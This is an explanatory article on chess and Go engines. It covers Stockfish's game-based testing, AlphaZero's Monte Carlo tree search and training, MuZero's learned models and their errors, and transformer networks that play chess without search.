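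Stockfish's network gets much of its judgement from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, whose neural network is much larger and slower than Stockfish's. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that the Leela team supplied billions of positions for training Stockfish 14. By version 18, Stockfish's developers could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions, all scored by a strong Leela network, according to the Stockfish 19 announcement. Stockfish's network learns to approximate these scores with a fraction of the computation, and the search makes up for some of its errors.

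The tablebases give the exact result of every ending with up to six pieces, so they offer a rough check on how good this judgement has become. They added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 11, 7 to version 12 and fewer than 3 to version 15. In 50,000 fast games with version 17.1, the developers found no measurable gain. Looking up a result takes time, so this doesn't show that Stockfish plays these endings perfectly, but in practice its own search and estimates have become about as useful as the exact results.

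### Choosing rules by playing games

Stockfish's developers choose its pruning rules by testing them in games, not by deriving them from a theory of chess. One rule skips a quiet move if a score for its past success is below −4,348 times the remaining depth, a threshold that no one could work out by reasoning about chess. Developers propose a change because it seems plausible, and a system called Fishtest then plays the changed program against the current one. Fishtest runs on volunteers' computers, and by Stockfish 16 it could use tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the Stockfish project.

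Fishtest tests a change by playing batches of games until the results favor one of two hypotheses strongly enough. In the first stage, the hypotheses are that the change is worth nothing and that it is worth 2 points on a variant of the Elo scale. After each batch, Fishtest calculates how much more likely the results are under one hypothesis than the other, and it stops when the ratio reaches about 19 to 1 in either direction. Each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. A change that passes normally goes on to a second stage, with six times as much time per game and a slightly higher standard.

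In July 2026, a developer proposed reducing the search further in positions where one side was already far ahead. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) records that the change passed the first stage of testing after 85,504 games and the second after 205,800. In the second stage, the new version won 53,879 games, lost 53,224 and drew the rest, a gain of about 1 Elo point, which no human expert could detect by looking at the moves.

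Results can also depend on how long the program has to think. The larger network layer of February 2026 failed the fast test after 189,184 games, of which it won 49,649 and lost 49,635. According to Stockfish's *Releases* (2026), it then passed the test with a longer time limit after only 37,902 games, and the developers adopted it. Some constants in the search code carry a warning that any change to them must be tested in games of at least three minutes a side, because their effect varies with the time available.

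In games with a minute a side, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as much thinking time to match version 17, so three years of small gains improved the program about as much as a computer 16 times faster would have. Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* partly fits this progress, since a trained network replaced the hand-written evaluation and testing uses enormous amounts of computation. But people still think of most of the search rules, and the gain came on the same hardware.

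The procedure resembles satisficing more than optimisation, because a change only has to clear a set standard and nobody shows that it is the best one available. The tests also measure average results against a closely related version of the program, so a rule that ruins play in one rare kind of position can still pass if it saves enough time elsewhere.

### Stockfish and Leela in 2026

Stockfish 19, the latest release, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in the developers' tests. On the most powerful hardware, version 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average. The developers no longer try to rate the program on the human scale because, according to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no human could score enough draws or wins against it to give a meaningful result.

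Nearly all long games between top programs end in draws when they begin from the normal starting position, so organisers choose openings that favour one side. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the programs play each opening twice, once from each side.

Stockfish beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the 2025 final of that event, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points under those conditions. It won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), and one of Leela's losses came when it ran out of time in a drawn position. Leela's large network needs graphics processors, so the two programs run on different hardware, and no match between them compares them at equal computing power.

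Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that a newer program, Reckless, took Leela's place in the 2026 final. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 for its 19th title and its 12th in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

Leela remains close to Stockfish in direct play. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), Jouni Uski noted that Leela scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the division that led to the 2026 final, though Uri Blass objected that there were too few games for the result to count. Leela also won a 100-game match, played fast and without prepared openings, by 50.5–49.5. In *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match*, Uski pointed out that Stockfish lost one winning position on time, which decided the match. Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish because it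 uses its network to choose which moves to search as well as to judge the positions it reaches.

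## AlphaZero: search guided by learned judgement

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. In its first match with Stockfish, in 2017, it searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and won without losing a game. Its neural network estimated which moves were worth examining and how good the resulting positions were.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

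The method began with Go, where alpha-beta search had never worked well. A player has up to 362 choices at each turn, counting a pass, and games usually last for hundreds of moves. Progress came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a search tree one position at a time and favours moves that look promising or have been little explored. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how MCTS shocked researchers who, like Plaat, had grown up with minimax and its principle of trying every move, because it deliberately skipped some moves yet played Go much better. Early versions reached strong amateur level by judging positions with rollouts, which play the game out to the end using fast, crude moves.

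AlphaGo added two neural networks. The policy network estimated how likely each move was to be worth playing. This network learned first by predicting the moves of human experts and then by playing against itself. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

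The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play, merged the two networks into one with two outputs, and removed the rollouts. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero followed within months. It dropped the features that suited only Go, such as treating rotated boards as equivalent, and allowed for draws. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, with almost the same settings.

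### One pass of the search

The network takes in a position and returns a probability for every legal move (the policy) and a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win (the value). For each move a from a position s in the search tree, the program stores

- P(s,a), the probability that the network gave the move
- N(s,a), the number of times the search has tried it
- Q(s,a), the average value of the positions that those tries reached, which starts at 0.

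Each pass down the tree, called a visit or simulation, has four steps.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score at each turn until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree, with its legal moves.
3. Evaluation: it runs the network once on the position, which supplies the probabilities for the new moves and a value for the position itself.
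4. Backup: it goes back up the path, adds 1 to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each average with the new value. The sign changes at every ply, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The scores in the first step come from a rule called PUCT, short for "predictor and upper confidence bound applied to trees":

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

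N(s) is the total number of visits to all the moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries that move and grows slowly while the search tries others. When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, since an average over a few visits may be high by chance.

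DeepMind's first papers did not give the value of c. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), Facebook's reconstruction of the system, tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5, and 1.5 worked best. In the final version of AlphaZero, c rises slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 visits and 5.2 after a million. *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (ÚFAL, 2021), from a course at Charles University in Prague, points out that no AlphaZero paper explains the change.

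### How a low probability starves a move

Suppose a position has three moves, and c is 1.5. The network gives move A a probability of 0.60, B 0.35 and C 0.05. For simplicity, suppose every visit to A returns a value of +0.2, every visit to B +0.1 and every visit to C +0.5. C is the best move by a wide margin, but the program has no evidence of this until it visits C. All the scores start at zero, so let the first visit go to A.

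| Visits so far (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.08 | A |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.11 | B |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.13 | A |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.15 | A |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.21 | B |
| 23, 9, 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 | C |
| 23, 9, 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.72 | C |

The search does not try C until the 33rd visit. That visit reveals C's high value, so C receives every visit up to the 64th. But the program plays the most visited move, and C does not overtake A until the 56th visit. A search that stopped at 50 visits would play A, even though it had already found that C was worth more than twice as much.

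The delay grows a hundredfold when a move's probability falls tenfold. An untried move has a score of c × P × √N(s), and the search can't visit it until that score exceeds the average value of its best rival. If the rival is worth +0.3, the position needs at least 400 visits before the search tries a move with a probability of 1 percent, and at least 40,000 before it tries one with a probability of 0.1 percent.

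AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second, so it makes 40,000 visits in half a second and soon tries even unlikely moves at the top of the tree. Most positions further down receive only a handful of visits, and a low probability there has much the same effect as forward pruning. Unlike Stockfish's move-count rule, AlphaZero never rules a move out, and with enough visits it would try them all. But a quiet sacrifice to which the policy network assigns a low probability may get its first visit too late.

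### Averages instead of minimax

MCTS also differs from minimax by averaging its evaluations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) argues that this suits a neural network, whose judgement is powerful but sometimes badly wrong about a particular position. Averaging over many positions lets errors in opposite directions cancel, whereas minimax carries the largest errors to the top of the tree, as in Nau's games with independent squares.

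A drawback of averaging is that a move's value falls slowly after the search finds a refutation. If nine visits to a move average +0.4 and the tenth finds a refutation worth −0.9, the average only falls to +0.27. The selection rule then sends most later visits to that reply, because it is the opponent's best, and the average turns negative after four more visits to it. With enough visits the average approaches the minimax value, but a short search may end before then.

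### The training loop

The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play. It improves by repeating a cycle. The program plays games against itself and runs a search before every move, with 800 visits in AlphaZero's case. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, and at the end of the game it also stores the result. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

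l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1), v is the value the network predicted, π(a) is move a's share of the visits and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. The first term is smallest when the network predicts results correctly, and the second when its probabilities match the search's visit shares. The last term, scaled by a small constant k, discourages large weights θ.

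In the three-move example, the network initially gave the moves probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 percent. After 64 visits, the moves' shares of the visits are 36, 14 and 50 percent, and training moves the network's probabilities towards those shares. If they match exactly, the second term falls from 1.83 to 0.99. The next time a similar position comes up, C starts with a much higher probability, and the search can spend its visits looking further ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) explains that the policy controls the breadth of the search by narrowing the choice of moves, and the value controls its depth by making it unnecessary to play on to the end.

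A network that only imitated its own searches could get stuck, because a move with almost no probability would get no visits, and its probability would have no chance to rise. During training, the program therefore mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the top of the tree. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise made up a quarter of the mix. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also chose its moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games would differ.

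### What policy improvement means

In this field, a policy is any rule for choosing moves. Policy iteration is a classic method that alternates between estimating how well a policy does and using the estimates to improve it. Silver and colleagues call MCTS a policy improvement operator because it takes the network's move probabilities as input and usually returns much better ones.

Later work showed more exactly what the search computes. Suppose the visits have spread out until every move has the same PUCT score, Z. Rearranging the formula gives each move's share of the visits as roughly

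share(a) = λ × P(a) / (Z − Q(a))

where λ is c√N(s) divided by the number of visits plus the number of legal moves, and Z takes whatever value makes the shares add up to 1. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that these shares solve an optimisation problem. They give the highest average value after subtracting a penalty, weighted by λ, for straying from the network's probabilities. The penalty weakens as visits accumulate, so the search defers to the network early on and to its own findings later. For the example after 64 visits, the formula gives 34, 15 and 51 percent, close to the actual 36, 14 and 50.

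*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that the match is exact only as the number of visits grows without limit. A short search can make the policy worse. After 32 visits in the example, A has 72 percent of the visits, B has 28 percent and C has none. A player who chose moves with those probabilities would average +0.17, compared with +0.18 for the network without search, and training on them would teach the network never to play C, the best move. Grill and colleagues argued that when visits are few, the network should be trained on the solution of the optimisation problem instead of the visit counts.

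More visits don't remove the other sources of error. Policy iteration guarantees steady improvement if it has an exact value for every position. AlphaZero has only estimates from the network it is trying to improve, and that network learns only from the kinds of positions that arise in its own games. A blind spot that both sides share may never cause either side to lose a game.

*ELF OpenGo* reports that its program became weaker for part of its training. Tian and colleagues found this by playing versions from different stages against one another. A rating based on whether each version beat the one before had risen almost continuously. DeepMind had reported smooth progress for AlphaGo Zero. That program used a new network to generate games only after the network had won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best one so far, a check that AlphaZero dropped.

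Tian and colleagues also tested their program on 100 ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. A single distant stone often decides whether the chase succeeds. Human beginners learn to read ladders after a few examples, but the program still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 visits a move instead of 1,600. It was still far stronger than any human, and an earlier version had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

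### Strength with and without search

DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and compared it with its predecessors at five seconds a move. One of the programs in the table below, AlphaGo Master, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, and GPUs are graphics processors.

| Player | Learned from human games | Hardware | Elo rating |
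|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | No | not given | 3,055 |

The last player always chose the move the network rated most probable. Although it never looked ahead, it came within 89 Elo points of the program that had beaten the European champion. But it was 2,130 points weaker than the same network with search. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against that version, though a gap that large has to be extrapolated from games involving players of intermediate strength.

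The first 3,055 points and the rest all depend on both judgement and search, because the network learned its judgement from millions of earlier searches, and the search would be nearly useless without the network to direct it. More search still helped after training. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of visits added about 200 Elo points to their finished program, although the gain shrank at high visit counts when the program played Black.

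Training on human games worked less well than self-play. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted the professionals' move in 54 percent of positions, compared with 49 percent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within a day.

### The matches with Stockfish

AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish 8, in 2017, consisted of 100 games. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. The conditions were open to several objections:

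- Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for difficult ones.
- Stockfish had a transposition table of one gigabyte. At 70 million positions a second, it searched about four positions a minute for every byte of the table.
- It had no opening book, although its developers had never designed it to work out openings from scratch.
- It ran on ordinary processors and AlphaZero on four TPUs, so nobody could say whether the better method or the better hardware had won.

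*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the peer-reviewed paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (December 2018), was partly a reply to doubts about AlphaZero's earlier match against Stockfish. In *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a thread on a Go forum, Uberdude (2018) called the new match "hopefully a better test than the last one". The paper reported 1,000 games in which each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC championship. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won by wide margins against a January 2018 version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book.

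These results answer most of the objections, but they also suggest that the first match overstated AlphaZero's advantage. AlphaZero scored 64 percent in 2017, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57 percent in 2018, a lead of about 52. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. AlphaZero won both matches against versions of Stockfish that did not yet have a neural network.

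In shogi, AlphaZero won 91 percent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero.

The objection about hardware is harder to meet, because Stockfish can't use TPUs. The 2018 paper answers it indirectly, by reporting that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it was searching about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. The paper also follows AlphaZero's search in one game from the match, from 100 visits to a million. As the tree grows, the search shifts from one pawn push to another, which AlphaZero eventually plays.

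Silver and colleagues call this selectivity arguably more human-like, in the spirit of Shannon's Type B. That is fair when AlphaZero is compared with Stockfish, but AlphaZero still searched far more than human masters do. It searched nearly 5 million positions in a minute, while the masters de Groot studied seldom considered 100 branches in a quarter of an hour.

Position counts also leave out how much computation each position takes. If AlphaZero's chess network had the same layers as the smaller AlphaGo Zero network, judging a single position took about 1.4 billion multiplications. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero would have done more than 100 trillion multiplications a second, far more arithmetic than Stockfish's processors could perform, even though its search was much more selective.

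### What the training cost

AlphaZero's search during a match also depended on computation done earlier, in training. To learn chess, it played 44 million games against itself. This took nine hours because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and others to train the network. The four-TPU machine that played the matches would have needed about 15 months to generate the same games. Shogi took 24 million games and Go 21 million. Tian and colleagues needed 2,000 GPUs and about 20 million games to reproduce the Go result, and described computation on DeepMind's scale as out of reach for most researchers. They also noted that the program needs orders of magnitude more games than a human professional to reach the same level.

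AlphaZero's small search is therefore not evidence that superhuman chess needs little computation. DeepMind moved much of the computation from the game to training, which it had to do only once. AlphaZero had no hand-written chess knowledge beyond the rules and the layout of the board, and it improved by using computation for search and learning. This fits Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* much better than Deep Blue does.

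But the training did not come close to searching chess exhaustively. At 800 visits every 40 milliseconds per chip, 5,000 chips can evaluate about 3 trillion positions in nine hours. Stockfish, at its speed in the 2017 match, would evaluate as many in 13 hours. Three trillion is less than one in 10^32 of the legal chess positions. Almost every position AlphaZero met after the opening in a match was new to it, so it had to rely on what it had learned from similar ones. Training improved its judgement about which moves to search, but that judgement remained fallible.

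The rules of the game were AlphaZero's one source of certainty. Its search applied them exactly at every step to determine which moves were legal, what position each one led to, and whether the game was over.

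## MuZero: search inside a learned model of the game

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero, but it searches without access to the rules. For each move it considers, a neural network predicts what will matter about the resulting position, rather than the position itself, and the search continues from that prediction. DeepMind also used the same method to train MuZero to play 57 Atari 2600 video games from the images on the screen.

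### What MuZero does without

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game in three places. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes what replaces the rules in each place.

| Question during the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What does this move lead to? | The rules give the exact position | A network predicts a substitute for the position |
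| Which moves are legal? | The rules remove illegal moves everywhere in the tree | The rules remove them only for the move about to be played |
| Is the game over? | The rules end the line and give the result | Nothing ends the line, and the network estimates its value as usual |

MuZero can therefore consider illegal moves deeper in the tree, or search past checkmate. This rarely causes trouble. Illegal moves never occur in the games it learns from, so the network soon gives them very low probabilities. The network also learns to keep predicting the same result once a game has ended.

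MuZero still depends on the game's real rules outside the search. It learns from games played under them, and the game supplies the legal moves in the current position and the final result.

### One step of planning

MuZero has three learned functions:

- The representation function, h, turns what the program has observed into a hidden state, which is a large block of numbers.
- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward.
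- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

Suppose MuZero is playing White at chess and considers moving a knight to f3. It calculates

s⁰ = h(the last 100 positions)

p⁰, v⁰ = f(s⁰)

r¹, s¹ = g(s⁰, knight to f3)

p¹, v¹ = f(s¹)

The program needs a history this long to predict draws. The probabilities p⁰ help select the knight move, through almost the same rule as AlphaZero's. The program then adds the new hidden state s¹ to the tree, uses p¹ as the probabilities for Black's replies, and passes v¹ back up the path. A later visit may follow the knight move with a pawn reply and calculate s² from s¹. Only the first line of the calculation involves a chessboard. The program stores each hidden state, so a visit needs at most one run of g and one of f.

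Chess has no rewards before the end of the game, so the search does not use the predicted reward r¹ there. In Atari games, players score points during play, so the search adds the points predicted along a path to the value at the end of that path.

### What the model has to predict

To train the three functions together, MuZero takes a position from a stored game, encodes it with h, and feeds the next five moves of that game through g one at a time. It compares its predictions at each step with what happened in the game, using the loss

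l = Σ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting position and the next five steps. As in AlphaZero, the last term discourages large weights, the policy target is each move's share of the search's visits, and the value target in board games is the final result.

Atari games can last 30 minutes, so their value target combines the next ten rewards with the search's estimate of what follows. Rewards are discounted by 0.3 percent for each step into the future. If the program earns only 10 points in those ten steps, all on the third, and the search after the tenth step estimates 200 more, the target is 0.997² × 10 + 0.997¹⁰ × 200, or about 204.

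The loss never compares a hidden state with the real board or screen, so the model can discard anything that doesn't help it predict rewards, values and good moves. In *MuZero*, an article on DeepMind's website, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) compare this to knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry without modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

In Atari, MuZero reduces about 885,000 numbers describing the last 32 screens to a hidden state of about 9,200, but in Go its hidden state uses about 92,000 numbers for a board of 361 points. The model simplifies the game by limiting what it has to predict accurately, rather than by always using fewer numbers.

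Researchers call a model value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the right values for those policies, whether or not it gives the right observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the more policies a model has to evaluate correctly, the fewer models qualify, until only the true one remains. A small model can therefore be good enough for the way an agent usually plays but wrong about other ways of playing.

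### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network did less computation for each position in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may store partial analysis, so that each further step deepens the program's understanding of the position.

Atari scores are on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is the score of human testers. R2D2 and LASER, each the best earlier program for its amount of training experience, learned without a model or search. MuZero Reanalyze is a version that learns more from each game by searching old positions again with its latest network.

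| Program | Screen frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |

Twenty billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play, and 200 million is about 39 days. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games and the human testers in 51. It did very badly in some of the others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero and the testers averaged 4,753 points. When a program never scores, its model has no examples of scoring to learn from.

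### How much the search adds

Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in 2020 that MuZero's strength in Go rose by more than 1,000 Elo points when its time per move increased from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds. AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules, improved almost identically. Using a learned model instead of the real rules therefore weakened MuZero very little in Go, even in searches hundreds of times longer than those it had trained with.

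In Atari, the trained program played well with no lookahead, choosing the move its policy rated highest. Its scores improved slightly as the search increased to about 100 visits a move, then declined a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought the model might be less accurate in Atari than in Go.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how much search contributes to MuZero by removing it from different parts of the system. They used eight tasks: three video games, including Pac-Man, three simulated bodies to control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They scored performance on a scale where 0 percent is an untrained program and 100 percent is the full MuZero.

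| Where the program used a full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| To calculate the training targets | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose moves after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it produced better games to learn from and better targets to imitate. Searching after training made a large difference only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Shallow search was often enough for training. Programs that looked only two steps ahead learned reasonably good policies even in Sokoban and Go.

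Model inaccuracy can't fully explain why extra search added so little, because scores rose by a median of only about 2 percentage points when Hamrick and colleagues let the trained programs search with the real simulator. Many of these tasks may need little lookahead once the policy is good. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) supports this explanation for Atari. Its program matched MuZero's scores by learning a model during training but choosing moves directly from the policy, without deep search.

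### Learning from two visits

MuZero can learn from small searches, but the original method fails if they are too small. It learned Ms. Pac-Man with six visits per move, fewer than the eight available actions. In *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) found that it failed to learn the same game with four or fewer visits, and 9×9 Go with 16 or fewer.

Search can make a program worse when it tries too few moves. Suppose three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Choosing at random with those probabilities gives an average value of 0.2. A program that searches with only two visits, one for each of the two most probable moves, never tries the third, so it gets 0.

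Danihelka and colleagues choose the moves to examine at random, according to their probabilities and without repeats. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability and examines the moves with the highest totals. It then adds a bonus to each of those totals that rises with the value it has found for the move, and plays the move with the highest new total. With two visits, the program in the example would examine the third move about 49 percent of the time. If the bonus is large enough, it plays that move whenever it examines it and scores about 0.49 on average. They proved that this method does at least as well on average as the policy alone, provided the values are correct.

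With this change, MuZero learned 9×9 Go reliably from two visits a move, and at 400 visits a move it did no worse than the original version on the full board. The two-visit limit applied only during training, and every program used 800 visits a move in the games that measured its strength.

### Where the model goes wrong

The proof assumes correct values, which a learned model may not provide. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the model's errors in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

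The model was accurate over short sequences of the program's own choices, but its errors grew as the sequences got longer and as the actions became less likely under the program's usual policy. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same program learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a deeper search won't reveal that a policy is better if the policy doesn't score better in the model.

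He and colleagues then tested how well the model supported a search without the learned value network and policy. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model and gave every action the same prior probability. The search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored the learned policy, the search did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but by a much smaller margin than a search with the real simulator. In Breakout, it never beat the policy.

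These are small tasks, and removing the value network makes the search rely on the model more than MuZero normally does. But the experiment shows that a low policy probability, which in AlphaZero saves effort at the risk of missing a good move, also keeps MuZero's search away from actions whose consequences the model predicts badly.

Value estimates have a similar weakness. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with one that examined every action equally, and performance fell sharply, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, five visits were enough to try each of the five actions once, but picking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy without search. The likely reason is that the value network had been trained on few positions that followed from unlikely actions and sometimes overrated them badly. Full-width search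 slowed Deep Blue, but here it also led to worse choices.

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) lists the same difficulty among the known failures of other planners that use learned models. A search for the highest-scoring plan tends to find plans that the model wrongly scores highly. Ordinary measures of accuracy may not reveal the problem, because different actions often lead to nearly the same next scene (*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, 2026). A model can therefore predict the scene well and still rank the actions wrongly.

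*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pass through a door and walk to the currently active goal. When the experimenters added noise to the one feature that indicated to the model which goal was active, the agent succeeded in 197 of 240 attempts, walked into a hazard in 35, and ran out of time in 8. The model's total prediction error did not reflect these differences.

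Chance is another problem for MuZero. The original version predicts a single outcome for each action, which suits chess and Go. But suppose a coin toss decides whether the next position is worth +1 or −1. Even a model that tosses its own coin with the right odds will often get a different result from the real toss. MuZero's loss then penalises the program for giving the two positions different values, although they should differ. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that the loss may therefore not lead to the correct values, even when the model is perfect.

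### Two limits at once

MuZero combines Simon's two departures from true optimisation, simplifying the problem and settling for a satisfactory answer. It searches a simplified, learned model of the game and examines only a small part of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes such a model as deliberately wrong about the world in general but right about the values that matter for the task.

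Simon's decision-makers choose their simplification, whereas MuZero learns its own through training, which keeps adjusting it to fit the results of real games. In Go, where MuZero learned from an enormous number of self-play games, the simplification was good enough for long searches to improve its play. The learned model was much less reliable in unfamiliar situations. When Hamrick and colleagues tested programs on new mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, scores with the learned model fell sharply beyond 125 visits a move. Even with the real simulator, scores fell beyond about 3,000 visits, because the policy and value estimates guiding the search were still imperfect.

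## Chess networks that play without search

After training, MuZero played most Atari games almost as well without search as with it. Chess is a harder test, because one overlooked reply can lose a winning game. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a program plays chess using a neural network's evaluations and looking no further than its own next move.

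### Learning from 15 billion Stockfish searches

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every distinct position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, covers about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion moves. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to evaluate them all.

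Stockfish gives its evaluations in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each evaluation, c, into a chance of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A one-pawn advantage becomes a 59 percent chance of winning, and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75 percent. The researchers divided the percentage scale into 128 equal intervals and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the interval for each move. Their largest network had 270 million adjustable weights. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value.

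This approach is amortised planning. The computation for planning is done once, in training, and the network reuses the result in all its later games. The network can't rely on memorised answers, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 test puzzles, and only 1.33 percent of their starting positions appeared in the training data.

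### Two ratings for the same network

The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast games) against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against bots on the same site. If both ratings were on one scale, the 596-point gap would mean an expected score of 97 percent for the higher-rated player. The ratings are imprecise because they rest on only 174 games against humans and 228 in the run against bots, but chance alone can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

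Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations. One is that humans often resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network has trouble finishing games it is winning. When several moves have a predicted value close to 100 percent, it has no basis for choosing the quickest win. In one game, a smaller version chose a forced mate in five moves when one in three was available. The network also keeps no record of its plan, so it may switch between winning plans until it makes a mistake or the game is drawn.

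The researchers partly fixed this by using Stockfish to choose among the top five moves when all five looked at least 99 percent likely to win. The program therefore had some help from search in finishing won games, which should also have reduced the advantage of playing opponents who resign.

The second explanation is that humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may have diverged. The third is that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which a chess master noticed in its games, and bots may exploit them more reliably than humans do. The experiments do not show how much each factor contributes.

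In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster" for such networks. Online ratings are much higher than ratings from games played in person, and nobody has tested these networks in long games. Blitz also gives human opponents little time to calculate. The 2,895 rating shows that the network plays very well, but not that it is superhuman.

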